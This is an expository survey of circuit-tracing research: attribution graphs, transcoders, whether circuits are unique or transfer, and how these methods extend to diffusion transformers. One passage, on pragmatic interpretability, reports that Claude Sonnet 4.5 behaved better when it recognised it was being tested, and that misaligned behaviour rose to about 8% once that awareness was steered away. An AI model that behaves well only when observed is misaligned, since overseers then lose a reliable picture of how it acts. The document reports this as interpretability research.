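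Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute size of each edge as a share of all the edges entering the same node, and collect the shares in a matrix $P$. The total influence of one node on another, along paths of any length, is an entry of

$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \cdots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

In the example, "say Austin" supplies 3.2 / 4.2 = 76% of the logit's input. The Texas feature supplies the other 24% directly and all of the input to "say Austin", so its total influence is 24% + 76% = 100%. By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

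The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand, because individual features are often narrower than the concept of interest. For example, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Grouping makes the graph readable, but the groups depend on the researchers' judgement about which differences matter.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

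Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contains both routes. Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin", but Dallas features also have direct edges to "Austin". To test the two-step route, the researchers inhibited groups of features in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the group that promotes capitals in general, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the group that promotes capitals, the model gave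 answers that weren't capitals.

They also traced the same question about Oakland and replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with the California features from that graph. The model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than the inhibition results, since damage to the model would be unlikely to produce California's capital. Swaps to places that aren't US states sometimes needed larger changes, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this computation.

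A simpler prompt, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", gives evidence about how models combine information about a subject and a relation. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found one path from "plays" and "sport" that promotes sports in general, and another from "Michael Jordan" that promotes basketball. Suppressing the features on either path lowered the logit of "basketball" a lot but had less effect on the features on the other path. Lindsey and colleagues found the same two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both findings support the additive account that Chughtai and colleagues developed mainly on Pythia, and extend it to two other models.

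### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected to find features for rhyme and meaning combining at the last word, since a model that writes one token at a time could wait until then to choose a rhyme.

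The researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green" at a different token each time. This affected the final word only when they did it at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. In the original line, the "rabbit" features helped promote "like", which set up a comparison with a rabbit. Suppressing those features made the model choose wording that could lead to "habit".

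In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. This is strong evidence that the model can use a planned word to shape a whole line, but it doesn't show how often the model plans. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or the model may sometimes improvise.

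### Adding two numbers

Given "36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths. On one path, a feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and promotes sums ending in 5. On the other, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 promote sums near 92, and the two paths together favour 95.

The model needs features for pairs of digits because no feature can detect a sum in one step. Before the threshold is applied, a feature's input is a number that depends on the first operand plus a number that depends on the second. Its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 therefore add up to the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. A feature that is active for both 1+4 and 2+3 must also be active for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, neither of which equals 5.

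When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for an operand ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. This fits with separate paths. However, inhibiting the features for an operand ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. The experiments are better evidence for separate paths than for any precise account of how the last digit changes.

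The feature for 6 + 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the publication year, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal was founded ends in 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. But when they asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, rather than the computation they had traced.

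Researchers can check the labels of arithmetic features by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and seeing exactly when each feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues had first thought that a "6 + 9" feature responded to any sum ending in 5, based on the texts where it was active. Labels for vaguer concepts, which nobody can check this way, are probably less accurate.

### How often the graphs help

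Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. Even in those cases, they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The examples show that particular mechanisms exist but provide little evidence of how common those mechanisms are.

Error terms are one reason for failure. Ameisen and colleagues measure them with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than errors. The replacement score is stricter, counting only influence that traces all the way back to the prompt. In one example graph from the 18-layer model, the scores were 0.80 and 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output started at an error node. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness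 was almost the same at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37, because the paths are longer and errors can enter at more points.

Errors can also hide the most important part of a computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell what had triggered the refusal.

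### Explaining where heads attend

Because attention is frozen, the attribution graph also can't show why heads attend to a particular token. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output but leaves out the matching step that makes induction work, which Elhage and colleagues had already explained in small models.

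Kamath and colleagues filled this gap by splitting attention scores into pairs of features. Suppose the query position contains features with activities $a_i$ and directions $f_i$, and the key position contains features with activities $b_j$ and directions $g_j$. The score before softmax is

$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, f_i^\top W_{QK}\, g_j + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

Each term, called a QK attribution, measures how much one query feature and one key feature together raise or lower the attention score. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge to identify which heads need explaining.

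That second calculation is impractical with transcoders, because an enormous number of paths through different heads can link features several layers apart. Kamath and colleagues instead trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But edges through MLP layers are then no longer linear, so the method accounts for attention but makes the account of the MLP layers less reliable.

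In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads attended to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as the word after "Aunt". When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from "Sally" only in these heads' key computation, the model predicted common names for aunts instead. This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When the researchers stopped the other heads from changing their attention in response, they needed fewer than half as many, so self-repair was part of the reason so many had been needed.

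Some attention scores depend on several matches. In one example, the text contained "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ended with "Aunt Mary". The final "Mary" matched a feature for the token after "Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles matched each other. Each match raised the score separately, although the simple induction algorithm needs only the first.

The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another set does so when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer to "No". The same heads seem to check whether 18+5=23, which suggests a more general role in judging whether statements are correct. The researchers had assumed that the model first works out the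 banana's colour and then compares, but they found no clear sign of this.

QK attributions don't fully explain an attention pattern, because softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of all the others, and researchers have to look for the important negative terms by hand. They also don't explain where the features come from. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, for example, error nodes hid most of how the model had identified the correct answer.

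### Open tools and other kinds of model

In May 2025, Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, an open library for this kind of tracing. Researchers can use it to calculate and view attribution graphs and intervene on features, as long as someone has already trained transcoders for the model. Training the transcoders takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU.

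In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) made this easier with an open library for the whole process. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of 0.95 on GPT-2 and the Llama model. Both scores are higher than in Ameisen and colleagues' example, but the models and prompts differ. The library still freezes attention.

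Other researchers have applied the approach to new problems. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks for structural differences between the graphs of sound and faulty reasoning steps, and *DifFRACT* (2026) puts transcoders into an image generator. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) traces Gemma-3-4B-it, which accepts images and text, using a separate transcoder for each of its 34 layers. Features that combined what something looks like with what it means appeared only from about layer 20.

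Researchers gave a vision-language model pictures of Mars and Earth with the text "This is the planet". When they suppressed the visual features for Mars on the Mars picture and activated those for Earth, the later features and the output changed to match Earth. They also studied why the model miscounts a hand with six fingers. The model has features that can count objects in pictures, but its features for hands promoted "five" so strongly that they outweighed the features for "six". This explanation is plausible but rests on one model and on labels that people assigned by hand. Describing the roughly 1,000 features in a single graph took around 20 hours of H100 time.

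### Whether the replacement works like the original

A replacement model can produce the right outputs by a different method from the original model's. Cross-layer transcoders make this more likely, because a feature can write to several later layers at once. For example, an early MLP layer might detect Copenhagen and a later one might use that to detect Denmark. One early feature could reproduce both outputs, and the graph would then have no step from Copenhagen to Denmark. The sparsity penalty can encourage this, because one active feature may incur a smaller penalty than two. Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case in the "Zagreb:Croatia" example, where separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other and the cross-layer version did not.

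Interventions on the original model are the main way to check a graph, but some are less informative than they look. Ameisen and colleagues kept attention fixed and held the MLP outputs at set values up to a chosen layer. If feature A activates B in the graph, B activates C, and C promotes a word, then inhibiting A will lower B almost automatically. Only the effects on C and the word test the graph. The researchers also usually chose the layer where the intervention had the largest effect, and often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values. The results can therefore confirm the direction of an effect, but not its size.

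On the 18-layer model, they also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72. They then made the same small changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two models diverged more with each further layer. Larger transcoders didn't solve this, and they increased the errors in the size of the changes. The graphs therefore predict effects fairly well over a few layers but poorly over many.

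The two-step route from Dallas to Austin holds up well against this objection. Cross-layer transcoders tend to remove intermediate steps, so the Texas step is unlikely to be an artifact of the transcoder. The California swap also changed the original model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues got similar results on two-step questions in newer Claude models with J-lens vectors, which don't depend on a transcoder. The direct edge from Dallas to Austin is less certain, because a cross-layer transcoder could create such a shortcut. The objection has not been answered for the vision–language model, because Yang and colleagues ran all their interventions on the version with transcoders in place of its MLP layers.

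### Tracing without a replacement

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) introduces UNPACK, a method that traces the original model rather than a replacement. It needs one forward pass and no training, gradients or interventions. UNPACK relies on the fact that attention heads and MLP layers both write weighted sums of vectors. A head weights each position's value vector by the attention to that position, and an MLP layer weights each neuron's output vector by the neuron's activity.

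UNPACK works backward from the answer's logit. It divides the credit for each component's output among the values that component wrote, then divides each value's share among the earlier components that caused the head or MLP layer to select it. It repeats this until all the credit reaches the token embeddings. For heads, it can trace queries, keys and values separately, so it doesn't have to treat the attention pattern as given.

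Chen and colleagues tested it on 100 prompts from the name task. In GPT-2 small, the best version gave the right name the most credit on 97% of prompts, compared with 21% for a similar version that traced only keys. Some of this may only reflect the model copying the name, so they also measured credit towards the wrong, repeated name. Its first mention received 22.2% of the positive credit and its second mention only 7.3%. In matched prompts where the name in the second position wasn't a repeat, that name received 23.9% of the positive credit towards itself. The method therefore picked up the circuit's response to repetition. It also recovered the three main links between classes of heads that Wang and colleagues had found by patching.

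The results depend on how one divides the credit. Chen and colleagues tried six sets of rules, and the best one gave queries, keys and values a third of the credit each, a split they chose rather than measured in the model. MLP layers and early heads can also receive a lot of credit just because so many paths pass through them. To find the known links, the researchers had to look specifically at queries, keys or values, which they could do because they already knew the circuit. They haven't tested UNPACK on any other task, and its nodes are still heads and MLP layers, so it can't identify a step such as "Texas" as features can.

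## Whether a circuit is unique and carries over to other prompts and models

A model may have more than one way of doing a task, though researchers usually speak of "the circuit" for it. The 26-head name circuit was early evidence of this, because it averages over two mechanisms, one for each order of the names. In some newer experiments, researchers found very different subgraphs that each do the same task. In others, they found a single subgraph that mixes mechanisms the model uses on different prompts.

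### Two subgraphs that share 4% of their edges

*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a deliberate search for alternatives in GPT-2 small. The researchers ran DiscoGP, which learns a mask over the model's edges, on the name task. They then ran it again with a penalty for reusing edges:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DiscoGP}} + \frac{\lambda}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

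Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DiscoGP}}$ is the method's usual objective, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model. The set $R$ contains the edges the earlier search kept, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the new search becomes more likely to keep edge $e$.

The first subgraph had 1,158 edges and the second 1,289, out of about 32,500. With every other edge set to zero, each produced the right name on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 used by either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The subgraphs differ more in their edges than in their nodes. Each uses around 70% of the model's nodes, and the two sets of nodes overlap by 64.2%. On other tasks, mostly choices between grammatical forms, the overlap in edges ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%.

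Much of this difference comes from the penalty. When the researchers changed only the random seed, two subgraphs for the name task shared 18.5% of their edges, more than ten times the overlap expected by chance. Even with the penalty, 11 edges appeared in all 20 subgraphs. So the edges aren't interchangeable, and a search without the penalty tends to find some of the same ones again.

The overlap also depends on how much of the model's behaviour a subgraph has to reproduce. In these tests, it only had to make the right name more likely than the wrong one. The researchers repeated the search with Edge Pruning, requiring subgraphs to match the full model's whole output distribution. The least similar pair of circuits then shared 34% of their edges, compared with 6.4% when only the choice of name counted, which suggests that the stricter requirement allows fewer circuits but still more than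 one.

### Whether the intact model uses both

The experiment doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that both subgraphs are already active when the model runs normally, unlike the backup components that take over after damage. Zeroing about 96% of the edges gives the remaining components inputs they never receive in a normal run. A subgraph that solves the task with those inputs may do little in the intact model, or do something else.

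One of their measurements counts against the conclusion. After they removed the first subgraph from the full model, accuracy was 46.2%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second subgraph's 1,289 edges remained. If the second subgraph did the task independently in the normal model, accuracy should have stayed high. Perhaps the 96 shared edges are essential, or perhaps the thousands of other edges outweigh the second subgraph's contribution once the first is gone. The search also favors subgraphs whose removal leaves the model at chance, so the low accuracy is partly a result of the method. It would be more informative to remove only the 1,062 edges specific to the first subgraph and measure how far the logit difference falls.

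Some of the variation between circuits also seems to come from the type of ablation. The researchers ran ACDC several times, changing only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. When it replaced removed edges with counterfactual activations, 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all of them. With zero ablation, only 302 of 6,951 did. The zero-ablation circuits were also much larger, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

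### A circuit with three edges

The researchers started with the 11 edges common to all 20 subgraphs and looked for the smallest set that still worked. They found a chain of three edges: from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the value input of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. With only these edges, the model chose the right name 86.7% of the time.

Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head. On these prompts it normally attends to "Mary" and lowers the logit of "Mary", which works against the right answer. Its success in isolation is probably a side effect of the ablation. The head's queries and keys receive no input, so it attends equally to every position. It then lowers each word's logit in proportion to how often the word has occurred, and "John" has occurred twice. Suppose the prompt has 14 tokens and the head lowers a name's logit by 14 per unit of attention.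 The logit of "John" falls by 2 and that of "Mary" by 1, which favours "Mary". The isolated chain's answer would then depend on how often each name occurs, whereas in the intact model the same head pushes towards the wrong name. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but it follows from the head's weights and the inputs the researchers removed.

They also argue that none of the three edges is essential. Removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. These results are hard to explain, because removing one edge should already break the chain.

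As further evidence, the researchers ran searches that could not use the three edges. None found a subgraph with more than 80% accuracy on the full task. The researchers did find good subgraphs after splitting the prompts by the order of the names. But in each half, the right name always comes in the same place, so a subgraph could succeed by always choosing the first name, or always the second, without detecting which name is repeated. These subgraphs are therefore weak evidence that the model has another way to do the original task.

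### An argument from counting

The same paper gives a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. It treats each edge as adding a fixed vector to the model's outputs on a set of prompts, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' vectors. If no edge contributes more than $B$ to any output, one can divide the possible sums for circuits of $s$ edges into cells of width $\delta$. The number of cells is at most

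$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

where $D$ is the number of prompts times the number of outputs recorded for each. If there are more circuits than cells, two circuits must fall into the same cell and have nearly the same effect. If there are enough more, some pair in the same cell must also have few edges in common. Small differences in the logits don't change the answer as long as the top answer leads by a clear margin.

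Two circuits in the same cell agree with each other, but both could differ from the full model. The theorem rules this out by assuming that each circuit's logits are close to the full model's, which is most of what one would want to prove.

The proof also doesn't guarantee a match in GPT-2 small with 156 or more prompts. It counts one edge for each head and MLP layer, which gives 156 edges and at most $2^{156}$ circuits. Each additional prompt at least doubles $K$, so with 156 prompts the bound on the number of cells is at least as large as the number of circuits. GPT-2 small may still have low-overlap circuits, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

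In 2025, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues formally examined whether a fixed behaviour has only one mechanistic explanation, using small networks and simple tasks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* treats their study as the closest earlier work but notes that they define a circuit differently, so their findings don't apply directly to heads and MLP layers in a pretrained transformer.

### Several mechanisms in one circuit

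A search can also return a single circuit when the model uses different mechanisms for different examples. This can happen with methods such as EAP-IG because they average each edge's score over all the examples.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao demonstrated the problem by deliberately mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads a list of objects and boxes and must say what is in a particular box. The table shows the faithfulness of three circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each made of the top 5% of edges.

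| Prompts used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's circuit explains the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Its edges come almost entirely from the two separate circuits: 28% belong to both, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit, and 2% to neither. If we didn't know the prompts came from two tasks, the mixed circuit's high faithfulness could lead us to describe it as one mechanism.

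The researchers then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the subject matter or the number of items but not the rule for the answer. For each variant, they found a circuit using 600 prompts and tested it on 200 held-out prompts from related variants. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on a related variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than random variation could explain. They made 136 comparisons across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

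| Task | Pairs of variants | Both circuits transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some of the failures were large. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

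The seven pairs where neither circuit transfers are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. The 86 one-way results are more ambiguous. A three-name variant may require everything the two-name variant does and more, in which case its circuit would transfer to the two-name variant but not the reverse. The fixed circuit size may also have forced the search to leave out different edges for different variants. About three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the overall rate mostly describes that task. Circuits for the sequence task, which induction heads can do, transferred every time.

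The overlap between the circuits' edges did not predict transfer well. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer.

These findings make the phrase "the circuit for a task" doubtful, because other subgraphs may pass the same test. The task may also be the wrong unit to explain, since it may cover several of the model's mechanisms. A search usually shows only that a particular subgraph reproduces a particular measure of behaviour on a particular set of prompts, given one way of ablating the rest of the model. Rai, Geva and Yao suggest first grouping the prompts by which edges matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms, which is sensible because the groups depend on the same approximate scores as the circuits.

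### Larger models and other kinds of attention

Transfer between models is harder to test, since head 9.6 in one model has no fixed counterpart in another. Researchers can compare only the roles of components or the overall structure of a circuit. The name circuit's main roles reappeared in GPT-2 medium, but that model belongs to the same family as the original model.

The evidence from much larger models is mixed. Lieberum and colleagues applied circuit analysis to the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model in 2023. Venkatesh (2026) reports in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the standard techniques still worked at this size, but that the researchers only partly understood what the components they found represented.

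Venkatesh argues that the design of a model's attention matters more than its size. In standard attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Many recent models save memory with grouped-query attention, in which each head has its own queries but several heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The table shows how many heads one has to ablate, starting with the most important, to do 80% of the possible damage to performance on a task.

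| Model | Attention | Choosing the right name | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Standard | 5 | Can't do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Standard | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Standard | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Grouped | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The factual-recall column uses facts that all three models in a family know. The paper gives two different figures for the smallest Qwen model, one in a table and the other in the text. Venkatesh claims that factual recall collapses into a single bottleneck somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but if the smallest model's figure is 1, the count would show no such change.

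The Qwen circuits look more concentrated, but the comparison can't show that grouped-query attention is the reason. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two model families also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods. The factual questions were also worded differently for each family. Isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require training models that differ only in their attention.

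The counts may not measure the same thing either. Silencing one shared set of values affects all the heads that use it, six or seven in these Qwen models. If six ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B each silence a different shared set, they would affect 36 heads, more than the 22 in Pythia-1.4B. The apparent advantage of grouped attention on the induction task could then come entirely from how heads are counted.

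The bottleneck may also be a general dependency on the first layer rather than a circuit for recalling capitals. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts is in layer 0, the first layer. Ablating all the attention in that layer left factual accuracy at 1.7% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4.8% in the 7-billion-parameter one. But everything later in the model depends on the first layer, and in other models, deleting it ruins predictions on ordinary text. As a control for the name task, Venkatesh ablated random heads in the middle layers, which did no damage. The more relevant control would be to ablate the layer-0 head and measure the loss on unrelated text.

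A general dependency would also explain why the same Qwen heads ranked highest for both easy and hard facts. Venkatesh presents this stability as an advantage for monitoring models. The Pythia results were much less stable. In Pythia-6.9B, it took 93 ablations to disrupt recall of the facts that all three Pythia models get right, but only 4 for the larger set that this model gets right.

### Whether to aim for full reverse-engineering

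If circuits vary with the prompts, the metric and the method, complete reverse-engineering may not be a realistic goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from that goal. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on "proxy tasks", concrete tests where success would be evidence of progress towards the larger safety goal.

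This change came partly from the team's work on sparse autoencoders during much of 2024. The team tracked how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations, but couldn't say how much error was acceptable or what a lower error would make possible. Proxy tasks were more informative. For example, the team expected classifiers built on a few autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

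The pragmatic interpretability strategy takes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its example of useful work. The rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that such simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

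The example shows that an intervention can be useful without a full account of the mechanism or a unique circuit, but not that partial understanding is enough for every purpose. Ruling out a hidden behaviour would require knowing that no other mechanism takes over on untested prompts, and the results on variants of a task suggest that another mechanism easily can. The DeepMind team claims only that more researchers should take the pragmatic approach, not that ambitious work is useless or should stop.

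Some critics think the approach will steer researchers away from important discoveries. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their work would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes from smaller, practical steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability methods take more resources than methods that ignore a model's internals, but researchers judge both by the same results on proxy tasks. Over time, the field would keep whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. This is a real risk if proxy tasks become the only measure of success, though the autoencoder example shows that measures without a practical test can also mislead.

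*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the original goal, citing steady progress towards simpler and more rigorously faithful circuits, including those in weight-sparse models. That progress is real, but the most readable circuits come from small models trained to be readable, and some evidence suggests that even these circuits can misrepresent the model they came from.

### Cammarata's case that networks are already legible

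In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire and a co-author of "Zoom In", published the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". Its main claim is that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata now thinks that the "Zoom In" neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

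Cammarata's essay attributes most remaining mixtures to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes passages from the essay that give two examples from language models. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Cammarata decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali and found "pr" words in both.

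The essay also reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counts the two directions of a neuron's activity separately, as "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main function, roughly 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In GPT-2 XL, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. In 2023, Cammarata had been able to interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

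Mowshowitz points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison, so it doesn't measure a fiftyfold improvement in understanding. The models differ, and "one main job" allows for offshoots and ignores some weak activity. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much. He thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look like mixtures.

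If Cammarata is right, circuit analysis would gain readable nodes that belong to the model itself, so it would depend less on transcoders and other replacements. But labeling the neurons wouldn't show how they work together. Nanda worries, according to Hindustan Times, that one can understand part of what a neuron does without being sure of the rest. A neuron for pointed objects might have a quite different role when another neuron is also active.

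Cammarata proposes mapping the whole network, because each neuron researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing. This would also avoid part of the uniqueness problem, which arises when researchers keep a small subgraph and discard everything else. The plan is still speculative. A good test would be to predict, from the labels and weights alone, what the model will do on new kinds of prompt or after someone changes a particular neuron.

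## Applying these methods to diffusion transformers

Diffusion transformers, the models behind most current image generators, have attention heads, MLP layers and residual streams like those of a language model. But their output is a picture, so researchers can't compare a right next token with a wrong one and have to choose something else to measure before they can trace a circuit.

### How a diffusion transformer makes an image

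A diffusion transformer starts with random noise and removes it over several denoising steps. It usually works on a latent, a compressed grid of numbers that a separate network turns into pixels at the end. The transformer divides the latent into patches and treats each patch as a token. FLUX.1, an open model from Black Forest Labs, uses 1,024 image tokens for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, alongside 512 text positions.

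In training, the model receives a clean latent $x_0$ mixed with noise $\epsilon$. *Seg4Diff* (2025) sets out the version behind Stable Diffusion 3:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad v = \epsilon - x_0$$

Time $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (no noise), and the model learns to predict $v$ from $z_t$. To generate an image, it starts from noise and at each step subtracts its prediction multiplied by the length of the step. For example, if one number in the latent starts at −1 and should end at 2, the correct prediction is −3, and two steps of length 0.5 take the number from −1 to 0.5 and then to 2. A real model's predictions change from step to step, because pure noise contains no information about what the picture will contain. The same network runs at every step, and each step starts from the previous step's result.

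The network also adjusts itself to the amount of noise left. In simplified form, an MLP layer's update is

$$x' = x + g_t \odot \text{MLP}\big(a_t \odot \text{norm}(x) + b_t\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. Each block computes $a_t$, $b_t$ and $g_t$ from the current step and, in FLUX.1, a summary of the prompt. The first two change what the layer reads, and $g_t$ changes how much it adds to the residual stream. Within one step these vectors are constant, so the residual stream is still a sum of what the components wrote.

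Text influences the generated image through attention. Older image generators, built on the convolutional U-Net, have separate cross-attention layers, where image positions attend to the text, and self-attention layers, where they attend to each other. As *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) explains, joint attention instead puts text and image tokens into one sequence, so an image token's attention weights cover both kinds of token and add up to 1. Every token can attend to every other token, including later ones. In the first 19 blocks of FLUX.1, called double-stream blocks, text and image tokens have separate parameters and exchange information only through attention. The other 38 blocks use the same parameters for both.

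### What has to change in each method

As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines them, path patching and ACDC both need a task metric. In a language model, this is usually the logit difference. For an image, it might be a score for how well the picture matches a text, a person's judgement or the value of an internal feature. A match score can be ambiguous. If the text describes a cat, the score falls both when the cat disappears and when the whole picture becomes unrecognizable.

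Counterfactual prompts still work as long as both runs start from the same noise. Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, used such pairs to study "massive activations", the few entries of the residual stream with much larger values than the rest. When they copied these entries from one prompt's run into another's, the image moved towards the first prompt but kept much of the second. They also set the largest entries to zero, which ruined images in all five models tested. Zeroing an equal number of the smallest entries did little. The copying experiment is better evidence that the large entries carry meaning, because zeroing a large value changes the activity far more than zeroing a small one and so could do more damage even if the large values had no particular content.

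The logit lens has no direct counterpart in diffusion transformers because image tokens don't correspond to words. The model's progress from step to step is still simple to decode. Rearranging the equations above gives $x_0 = z_t - t\,v$, so the model's prediction at any step implies an estimate of the finished latent. Progress from block to block is harder to decode, because applying the model's last layer to an earlier block's image tokens would give numbers for each patch rather than words.

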